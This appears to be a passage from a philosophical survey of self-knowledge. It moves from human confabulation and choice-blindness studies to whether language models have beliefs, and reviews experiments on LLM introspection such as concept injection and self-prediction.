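Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a remedy. In the first experiment, published in 2005, people looked at two photographs of faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People pointed out the switch only 13 per cent of the time. Otherwise they seemed to accept the face they had rejected, and gave reasons for choosing it.

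If these people missed the switch, they were wrong about a choice they had made moments before, and their explanations can't have described what led to it. But they may still have been right about their present attitudes, since someone who looks at the second face and praises its smile may well like the smile.

But people who don't mention a switch may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the program switched the picture in 8 of 30 trials. People pointed out 56 per cent of the switches at the time. When the experimenters later explained the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, people identified about five in six of the switches they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at these switches, as pupils do when people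 are surprised. Those who had mentioned only some of the switches mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had made an error. Nine of the ten who had mentioned none had thought the switches were part of the experiment.

The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they had not mentioned. However, they also failed to identify almost half of the switches they had pointed out at the time, so the memory test must have missed many that they noticed. The 2005 results are harder to interpret, because someone who has just watched an experimenter hand her a photograph cannot attribute the switch to a computer error, and may trust her eyes over her memory.

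Grassi and colleagues confirm that people make up reasons. Eight of the ten participants who never mentioned a switch said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. But they had noticed the switches, so their invented reasons are evidence that they went along with the experimenter, not that they didn't know their own choices.

### People who know how they chose

Recent work also suggests that people can be good at reporting the causes of their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose 100 times between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size and the traffic nearby. People then reported how much each feature had influenced their choices. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the feature weights that best explained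 the choices.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted only 0.44 on average. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the others were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at saying which of three common shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got all three right, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

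Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers therefore pass Nisbett and Wilson's own test for awareness. The study concerns the causes of choices, but the weight someone gives to size is closely related to how much she cares about it, so the study is also some evidence that people know their preferences.

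The task may have made this easier than usual. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed everything they might consider. People might also have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, though those with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate. The results are compatible with those of the stockings experiment, because people consider a home's size when choosing, whereas nobody thinks of a stocking's position as a reason to choose it.

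### Reading one's own mind as one reads others'

Peter Carruthers has a theory that would explain why people invent causes so readily. He thinks that humans evolved a "mindreading" system for working out what other people think and want, and later began using it on themselves. The system has no direct access to attitudes. It starts from what a person sees, hears and feels, including the words and images that go through her mind, and interprets this in light of her situation. If she can recognise a state from sensory data alone, she can know about it without interpretation.

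The philosopher Krista Lawlor also thinks that people interpret themselves, and she gives an example in which this seems plausible. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her mind. She could be longing for another child or only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants one. Carruthers holds that people must interpret themselves even to know what they believe about the weather.

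If Carruthers is right, misleading evidence should make people misread their own attitudes just as they misread other people's. Someone who lost the ability to understand other minds should also lose the ability to know her own attitudes, whereas on Armstrong's theory the self-scanner could survive that loss. Made-up explanations fit the first prediction only loosely, because they are mostly mistakes about causes. The snake experiment counts against Carruthers, though one experiment is not enough to refute him, because on his theory the false heartbeat should have led people to say they were less afraid.

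The observers' poorer performance in Morris and colleagues' study doesn't refute Carruthers either. The observers saw the other person's choices but not what went through that person's mind while choosing, and Carruthers counts inner speech as evidence. Their performance is stronger evidence against Ryle's suggestion that people learn about themselves mainly by noticing what they do and say, though Ryle included silent speech in what people say.

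Georges Rey replies to Carruthers in *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*. "Self-blind" is Shoemaker's term for a rational person with no first-person way to know her own mind, and Rey takes Carruthers to think that we are all roughly like this about our attitudes. Rey agrees with Carruthers that Shoemaker's arguments fail and that only evidence can settle the matter. But he doubts that anyone could infer her attitudes from sensations, behaviour and context as reliably as people seem to know them. For example, a woman can say at once that she believes Sacramento is the capital of California, though nothing she has done or felt all week bears on it. Carruthers could answer that the question makes her think "yes, Sacramento", and that she interprets those words. She would then have to tell whether they expressed a belief or a guess, which is the same difficulty Coliva raised about judgements and wishes.

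Rey proposes a simpler mechanism. Computer files carry tags that record how programs have processed them, and he thinks mental states may carry something similar. A person would introspect by attending to these tags, which need not feel like anything. This would explain how she can tell a belief from a guess without interpreting herself. But it is still a hypothesis and needs evidence that the brain has such tags.

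### What made-up reasons might show

People confabulate when they invent reasons without meaning to deceive. Confabulation seems to be a problem for agentialists, who think that people know their attitudes because they form them for reasons. Sophie Keeling defends a version of agentialism in *Doxastic Agent's Awareness*. Someone opening a jar with her eyes shut can be aware of opening it because she is the one doing it. Keeling thinks that someone who concludes that it will rain is similarly aware of forming a belief, and that this awareness warrants her in saying that she believes it. Unlike Antonia Peacocke's account, Keeling's also applies when the person did not set out to discover what she believed.

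The awareness can be mistaken. A woman with low self-esteem might conclude that a friend likes her but go on seeking reassurance and keeping her secrets to herself. In Keeling's view, the woman doesn't believe the friend likes her. If she says she does, her claim is warranted but false.

In a 2018 paper, Keeling argued that confabulation supports the agency view. She thinks people have a rational obligation to be able to explain their attitudes by giving their reasons, and that they confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. One of Nisbett and Wilson's observations fits this. Someone asked how she came up with her mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to her, but if asked why she prefers a pair of stockings, she gives a reason. People seem to think that they should have reasons for a preference but not for remembering a name.

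Nisbett and Wilson would say the difference arises because people have ready-made theories about what causes preferences but not about how memory works. Even if Keeling's explanation is better, people can feel obliged to know their reasons and still be wrong about them, as the shoppers may have been. We therefore learn more from Keeling's argument about how people regard their attitudes than about how well they know them.

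### Are the theories about people at all?

Quassim Cassam and Hilary Kornblith criticize many philosophers for describing an ideally rational being instead of a human one. In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Cassam calls this being *Homo philosophicus*. Its beliefs always fit its reasons, so it can find out what it believes by asking what its reasons support. Nick, who still throws salt over his shoulder, can't rely on this method. Kornblith doubts that reflection helps people as much as philosophers assume. Like the shoppers, someone who examines why she holds a belief may find a plausible explanation that has little to do with the belief's real source. She may then become more confident without becoming more reliable.

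Rationalists can reply that their principles allow for exceptions. Moran says only that people *ordinarily* believe what they conclude when they deliberate. Stoljar's introspection principle holds other things being equal, and only when a person meets its background conditions. It also concerns conscious states, so the shoppers' failure to notice the effect of position is not a counterexample to it.

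This reply is reasonable as long as the exceptions are not too common. To find out how common they are, psychologists would have to measure how often people who are in a conscious state and meet the background conditions fail to believe that they are in that state. None of these experiments quite does that. Smithies's claims about ideally rational agents are even harder to refute with such evidence, but for that reason we also learn less about people from them.

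The reply does not answer Cassam's further complaint that, even if people reliably know that they believe it is raining, they seldom need to find this out. They are more likely to wonder whether they still love someone, or whether they are as fair as they think. The manager who undervalues foreign degrees could report her judgements correctly every time and still be wrong about how fair she is.

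## What would an artificial system need in order to know its own states?

The main accounts of self-knowledge describe people, or idealised versions of them, but most of their requirements do not seem limited to living things. Byrne, Moran, Shoemaker and Armstrong were not writing about computer programs, so any implications for artificial systems are inferred from their accounts. Stoljar has written about ChatGPT directly, and others have applied some of Shoemaker's ideas to language models.

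### What each account requires

On Byrne's inferential account, a system needs beliefs, a concept of belief and a readiness to infer "I believe that p" from "p", but it does not need to monitor its internal states. If a program that controls a boiler believes that a valve is stuck, it can find out that it believes this by reasoning about the valve. It does not have to assume in advance that whatever it comes to believe will be true, an assumption that is dangerous for some reasoners because of Löb's theorem. But the method guarantees a true conclusion only if the system believes the premise. A program that put "I believe that" in front of every sentence in a database would learn nothing about itself, because storing a sentence is not enough for believing it.

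Moran's account also requires the system's attitudes to respond to reasons, so that by deciding whether the valve is stuck, the system decides what it believes. Suppose the boiler program weighed the evidence and printed "the valve is stuck", while a separate routine ran the boiler as if nothing were wrong. The program would be like Nick, who concludes that spilling salt is harmless but still throws a pinch over his shoulder.

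Stoljar's introspection principle applies only to a rational system in a conscious state, though his notion of consciousness is inclusive and may not require feelings. The system must also meet his background conditions, one of which is that it must matter to the system whether it is in the state. It is hard to say when this is true of a program, because a user's question gives the program a task but the answer may not matter to it. On Shoemaker's constitutivism, a rational system with the concept of belief would already believe that it had whatever beliefs were available to it, so engineers would not need to add anything to give it these beliefs about itself.

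Armstrong's inner sense theory requires a mechanism by which a state causes the system to believe that it is in that state. Engineers could in principle add one to a system that reasoned badly. The state must cause a belief, not just a report. Running out of paper causes a printer's warning light to come on, but the printer presumably has no beliefs.

### Does a language model have beliefs?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network of connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text, then to give answers that people rate highly.

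Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, respond to some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. They argue that evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans came to track the truth as a means to that end. A model might likewise track the truth because this improves its predictions. But we can't discover its beliefs by offering it bets, as we can with people, because it can't receive payment. We also can't simply ask it what it believes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence levels models report break basic rules of probability.

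Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false. The pattern is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about questions to which the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
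- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Accuracy alone does not show that a pattern of activity inside a model represents what the model believes. Azaria and Mitchell trained small separate programs, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a pattern that marked what most Westerners believe might be just as coherent. Researchers can also test whether the model uses the pattern by altering it. If they shift the pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends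 taking a newspaper out in the rain, the model was probably relying on that pattern.

The failure of these probes does not show that models lack beliefs, a question Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports a further worry from Goldstein and Levinstein that a model's answers may vary too much with the wording of a prompt to express stable beliefs. Other philosophers think we can ascribe beliefs without looking inside the model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that if an extended conversation convinces us that we are dealing with a mind, we should accept this unless we have a special reason to distrust that impression.

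The four conditions concern beliefs about the world, but we could extend them to higher-order beliefs. If a model knows its own beliefs, its pattern for "I believe that Paris is in France" should change when researchers alter its pattern for "Paris is in France". This change would be evidence that the model's higher-order beliefs depend on its first-order ones, but not of how they do, since Byrne's inference and Armstrong's scanner would both produce the same change.

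### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts to know about:

1. Thinkers are by nature rational, so if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The reason for step 2 is that all of ChatGPT's evidence would be about words, and how often the word "bananas" follows certain other words is poor evidence about bananas.

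In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject step 1, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference, and inferring is thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still counts it as an inference. But Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a supposed thinker that *never* responds correctly to its evidence. We may recognise the pupil's mistake as an inference only because she usually does better, so the example does not refute step 1.

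Step 2 seems the weaker premise, particularly for 2026 models. Millière and Buckner report that leading models increasingly solve advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. If such a model thinks at all, it would be strange if none of its conclusions followed from its premises. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that its premises are still about words, but a model that learned from the statistics of words need not reason from premises about words, just as someone who learned about bananas from books does not reason from premises about ink.

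However, the proofs do not establish that models think. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that the steps a model writes down can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right, so a written proof may not record an inference. The argument from rationality therefore does not show that current models lack thoughts, but we can't tell from their proofs alone that they are rational in the way Stoljar's introspection principle requires.

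Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities when prompted for predictions. If so, Smithies's claims about ideally rational agents do not apply to such systems. Stoljar's principle might still apply, since he thinks most ordinary people are rational enough for it.

Gottlieb and colleagues think that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another, as someone might think of France on hearing "Paris". Associations change through repeated exposure or reward, not through reasons, and Gottlieb and colleagues argue that developers change models in much the same way. They also hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, and these stay fixed during a conversation. On this view, a model that is told Baltimore is not in Texas can't come to believe it or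 act on it as a reason.

If they are right, models can neither follow Byrne's schema as an inference nor make up their minds in Moran's sense. But a belief does not have to last. A woman who could no longer form lasting memories might accept a correction and reason from it until she forgot it. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily during a conversation. Even a purely associative system could have a tendency to move from "p" to "I believe that p", which Conlan and colleagues thought was the most Byrne could defend.

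### Learning to write "I believe"

A model could also produce "I believe that it is raining" without any self-knowledge, because people have written many sentences like it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" for this reason.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where models' statements about themselves come from, using two families of small models whose developers had published the training text and intermediate versions. The standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from the vast body of text used first in training, but common in the much smaller set of sample dialogues used afterwards. When asked for its own diary, one of the trained models described a typical human day. Leaving out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the models' self-descriptions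 more than any of her rewordings of the question.

Šekrst argues that a system's report is evidence of the state it describes only if the report is about that system and depends on that state. None of the models met both conditions. She adds that this discredits the models' denials of consciousness as much as their affirmations, since training produced both.

Her argument is strong for consciousness and the diary, but it may not extend to every report of belief. Children also learn the words "I believe" from other people. Suppose a model believes that a train is late, and has learned from human text to put "I believe that" in front of what it would otherwise assert. Its report would depend on its belief and would be true, for the reason Byrne gives, provided "I" referred to the model. It would express self-knowledge only if the model also had the concept of belief.

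*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that a language model's words have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. If so, its "I believe that the train is late" would not report anything. But even if a system's words are meaningless, it might conceivably have higher-order beliefs that it could not express.

### A poem and a temperature setting

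Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under this definition, a model introspects if what it reports about its own inner workings is correct and those workings helped to cause the report. They apply the definition to two cases involving Google's Gemini models.

In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked a model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It described brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants and reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A charitable reader could match parts of this description with real events, such as the rhymes in the opening lines influencing the later ones. But they think the model was almost certainly imitating how human writers describe their work, so they do not count this as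 introspection.

The other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the model was asked to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered that its temperature was low, while at a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that it was high. Its answers were not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often they were. They count the correct answers as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer.

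Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that the model is only drawing a conclusion from its past behaviour. Someone who rereads her own muddled paragraph and infers that she must have been anxious is not introspecting. The model likewise has no peculiar access to its temperature, because anyone could have made the same judgement from the same sentence. Comșa and Shanahan could accept this. Their definition follows theories on which people know their own minds much as they know other people's, though they take no stand on whether those theories are true of people. But temperature is also not much like a mental state, because it affects which words the model produces, not what it believes or wants.

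### Whose state is it?

Zakharova also uses Shoemaker's idea that some judgements are immune to error through misidentification. If I feel hungry in the usual way, for example, it makes no sense for me to wonder whether the hungry person is me. The judgement about temperature lacks this immunity, because the sentence about elephants could have come from another model.

She concludes that language models do not introspect, but the objection seems to apply to this method, not to every method a model might use. A system that reasons from "the valve is stuck" to "I believe that the valve is stuck" does not have to identify anyone as the believer. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model given the record of another model's conversation could continue as if it had taken part. It might then wrongly report that it had believed something earlier. But if the model accepted a claim in the record and concluded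 that it now believes that claim, it would be right.

Zakharova also argues that a language model is not a lasting subject. Computers in several places may handle different parts of one conversation, connected only by a transcript that the system rereads at each turn. She thinks that a subject lasts only if its mental states are connected in the right way, for example through memories and persisting beliefs, and that a transcript can't provide this. Since introspection takes time, no subject would last long enough to do it. She expects the objection that even a momentary subject could introspect, and answers it with the argument about misidentification. The objection seems good in the case of belief, because the step from "p" to "I believe that p" is very short.

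A model can also play a character, and a character may have beliefs only in the sense that people in novels do. If a model plays someone who thinks the earth is flat, "I believe that the earth is flat" may be true of the character but not of the model. To report its own beliefs, a system would have to distinguish what it believes from what it only pretends to believe, just as a person must not apply the doxastic schema to suppositions.

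### Five objections to machine introspection

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may really introspect, and perhaps better than people do. They reject five objections:

- The training text contains no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, but mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, distorts what models report about themselves.
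- Models themselves deny having inner experience.
- Models only mimic language and do not understand it.

How serious these objections are depends partly on which account of self-knowledge is right. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that introspective results may be impossible to work out from statistical patterns in text. This is a problem if the model has to report how it wrote a poem, but less of a problem for belief if Byrne is right, because a system that has learned about the world needs no separate way to find out what it believes. Šekrst's findings support Cappelen and Dever about denials, since a trained denial is no evidence that a model lacks inner experience, but they also strengthen the objection about reinforcement learning.

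Cappelen and Dever also suggest that models could use their skill at recognising patterns to develop better theories of mind than people have, and so become more reliable introspectors. A better theory would help a model interpret itself, as Carruthers thinks people do. But it would presumably also help the model interpret other systems, so the model might know its own states well without having any special access to them.

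Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, points out that people rarely write sentences like "I can't access my internal states", so a model that could not introspect would be unlikely to say so. Ackerman therefore recommends testing models the way researchers test animals, with tasks that require them to act on their internal states instead of describing them.

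## What have experiments on language models found?

A model can learn to talk about itself from human text, so experimenters check its reports against other evidence, such as its later behavior or a change they have made inside it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's responses from records of how the first had behaved. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Binder and colleagues argued that the first model was drawing on information about itself that the second lacked.

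The first model may simply have worked out its response and then reported it. If someone asks whether the next animal you name will be a mammal, you can think of an animal and check whether it is one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues allow for this explanation. This procedure resembles the transparency method and gives the model peculiar access, but it does not require the model to monitor its own states.

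Another, simpler explanation is similarity. A woman may predict what her twin will order in a restaurant better than a stranger could, although she has no access to her twin's mind. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues studied models' judgements about language and found that models predict other models better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

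Models can also describe tendencies that researchers have trained into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews several such experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This resembles the study in which people reported how much a home's size or traffic had influenced them, and it raises a similar doubt. Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing how they were deciding.

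In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this by having models reason about their own temperature settings. The models could seem to introspect by Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition but still fail this stricter one.

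### Implanting a thought

Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He tried to get firmer evidence by changing a model's internal state himself, so that he would know what a correct report should say. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. His technique, concept injection, works like this:

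1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the recording for "dust". What remains is a pattern that stands for dust.
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
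4. While the model is processing this question and answering it, add the pattern for dust to its activations at the same layer.
5. Have another model grade the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning dust, and then correctly identifies the thought.

Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the pattern at the best strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

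A model's report of an injected thought is better evidence of self-knowledge when it comes before the model has written anything about that thought, because the model can't have learned of it by reading its own output. In one failed trial, Claude first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. It could have learned this by reading its own words, as anyone else could.

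An injected pattern might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The pattern might instead make the model more likely to talk about dust, with the claim to detect a thought serving only as a way to bring it up. But when Lindsey changed the instructions so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

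The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. Lindsey injected a concept as before but asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The proportion of "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Even in the best conditions, the model usually failed. Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, while strong ones often made the model ramble about the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. In one trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." He also warns that successful answers may contain invented details. Claude described some injected thoughts as intrusive or out of place, but the experiment does not show whether these descriptions were accurate.

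The additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to affect how accurately a model reports injected thoughts. Models without this training often claimed to detect a thought when nothing had been injected, and none of them did better than chance. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms. So a model's willingness to report an injected thought depends partly on how its developers have taught it to talk about itself, as Šekrst found with models' denials of consciousness.

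### Did you mean to say that?

People who use a language model can sometimes write part of its reply. Lindsey used this to test whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else wrote for it. He showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say this, it usually replied that the answer had been an accident.

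Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the original sentence. Claude now accepted the answer as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the answer. Lindsey concludes that Claude was using its earlier activations to check what it had been about to say.

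The invented reasons resemble those that people gave in the choice blindness experiments. But Lindsey's experiment is also evidence that the model can check its intentions, because he had to alter its earlier state to deceive it. Alternatively, the injection may have made the original sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer when the model reconsidered the sentence. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but this does not rule out that explanation, since someone can read every word of a sentence correctly and still have odd associations with it.

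The injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey infers that different mechanisms are involved. If he is right, introspection in language models would be a collection of separate abilities, as pluralists think it is in people.

Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while avoiding the thought. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums, but it was usually still present when he told them not to. This is some evidence that models can control their internal states, though Lindsey notes that this control may not require awareness of those states.

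### Detecting tampering or noticing something odd?

Singh and colleagues argue that passing a test shows that a model inspects its own internal states only if the test meets two conditions. First, the model must not be able to find the answer from the text it has received. They call this privileged access, though in Byrne's terms it is closer to peculiar access. Second, the model's report must come from a representation *of* its internal state, not just from the state itself. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers at some layer became unusually large. Its reports would often be right, but they would come from the activations themselves and not from a representation of them.

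Singh and colleagues found that some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her, with labels calculated from the models' own activations. After seeing some examples, the models could label new descriptions better than chance. But the labels largely followed what the descriptions meant, so a model could have worked them out from the text. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary feature of the activations, unrelated to meaning, the models did little better than someone who always guessed the more common label. This is a hard test, since even a person who knows her own mind well could not report the activity of an arbitrary group of brain cells. Still, the result shows that the models' original success did not require introspection.

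Another of these experiments was about something closer to belief. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false information that conflicted with what they had learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the same task. These saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's processing or to the conflicting information. They did at least as well as the models:

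| Model | Answer whose strength was predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Learned in training | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Given in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Learned in training | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Given in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

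Concept injection meets the first condition, because the model cannot tell from the text what Lindsey injected. Singh and colleagues object that it does not meet the second. In Lindsey's experiment, the model was in an unusual state in exactly the trials where he had injected a concept, so it might have been reporting only that something was odd.

To distinguish between these explanations, they added trials in which the model read in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were not changed. Only Anthropic can alter the activations of the models Lindsey tested, so they used models whose weights are public. Two of these, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, gave results like Claude's in the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. By that standard, Llama would be considerably better at introspection than Claude. But both models also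 often reported an injected thought when they had only read that they were obsessed with something.

Singh and colleagues then had the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injected thought, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, also failed this test, though it had done fairly well on the original one.

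This is good evidence that these models cannot detect tampering as such, but weaker evidence that they do not notice their own states. A woman can know which tune is in her head without knowing whether it came from the radio or a scientist's electrode. Singh and colleagues accept this point. A model could also have recognised a manipulated prompt by rereading it, so it may have made mistakes partly because it did not understand the choice it had been given.

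A general sense that something is odd does not by itself explain how Claude could name the concept, but injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model is introspecting. Perhaps the unusual state leads the model to say yes, and the injected pattern then leads it to say "dust". Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the concept, which fits the first half of this explanation. Lindsey's finding that random patterns rarely worked, even at greater strength, counts somewhat against the explanation, since random patterns should seem odd too.

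### Signals that do not reach the answer

Some models may detect more than they report. In an experiment described in *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), researchers injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it was processing an earlier part of a conversation, and later asked it about them. The model nearly always denied that anything had happened. But when the researchers translated the activity at its intermediate layers into words, they found clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs weakened in the last few layers, just before the model produced its answer.

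The researchers then added accurate information to the prompt about how a model might introspect. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information, where perfect identification would score about 3.2. It therefore had partial information about the concept as well as information about the disturbance.

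It is unclear whether a model has a higher-order belief when a signal inside it carries the right information but the model denies noticing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein would ask whether the model uses the signal, and here it seems to do so only when the prompt encourages it to. The signal might also be only a first-order trace of the injected concept, a possibility that Singh and colleagues want researchers to rule out.

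Other work on public models gives less support for introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also makes models more likely to say yes to irrelevant factual questions, and concludes that current public models do not meet the conditions for introspection. Lindsey had found no general shift towards saying yes in Claude Opus 4.1.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments on concept injection and repeats several of them on a wide range of models. He also examines how models' tendency to deny having mental states affects their answers, and how much of the results can be explained without introspection. He finds the evidence "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in public models, and he thinks this weakens the case for introspection in general. The most promising candidates are models whose internals only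 their developers can examine, so he holds that researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different.

All these results may also become outdated quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44 per cent of the original effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had become much weaker. Many of the effects that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make. Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models were the best at detecting injected thoughts, so newer ones might do better than Opus 4.1. But capability did not predict success among the other models he tested, and greater capability would not remove the objection that a model may be detecting only that something is odd.

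### Moorean sentences

Another kind of experiment tests whether models understand the connection between asserting something and believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. They compared each sentence with a sensible one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't").

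The models generally accepted the sensible sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictory ones least often, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not make the models more likely to accept them, so the models were not just rejecting wording they had memorised.

In another version of Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." Like Wittgenstein's railway announcer, she has not asserted the first part. The models accepted the sentence more often in this case, by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 if they reasoned in writing before answering. For the sensible sentence, the increases were only 15 and 6 points respectively.

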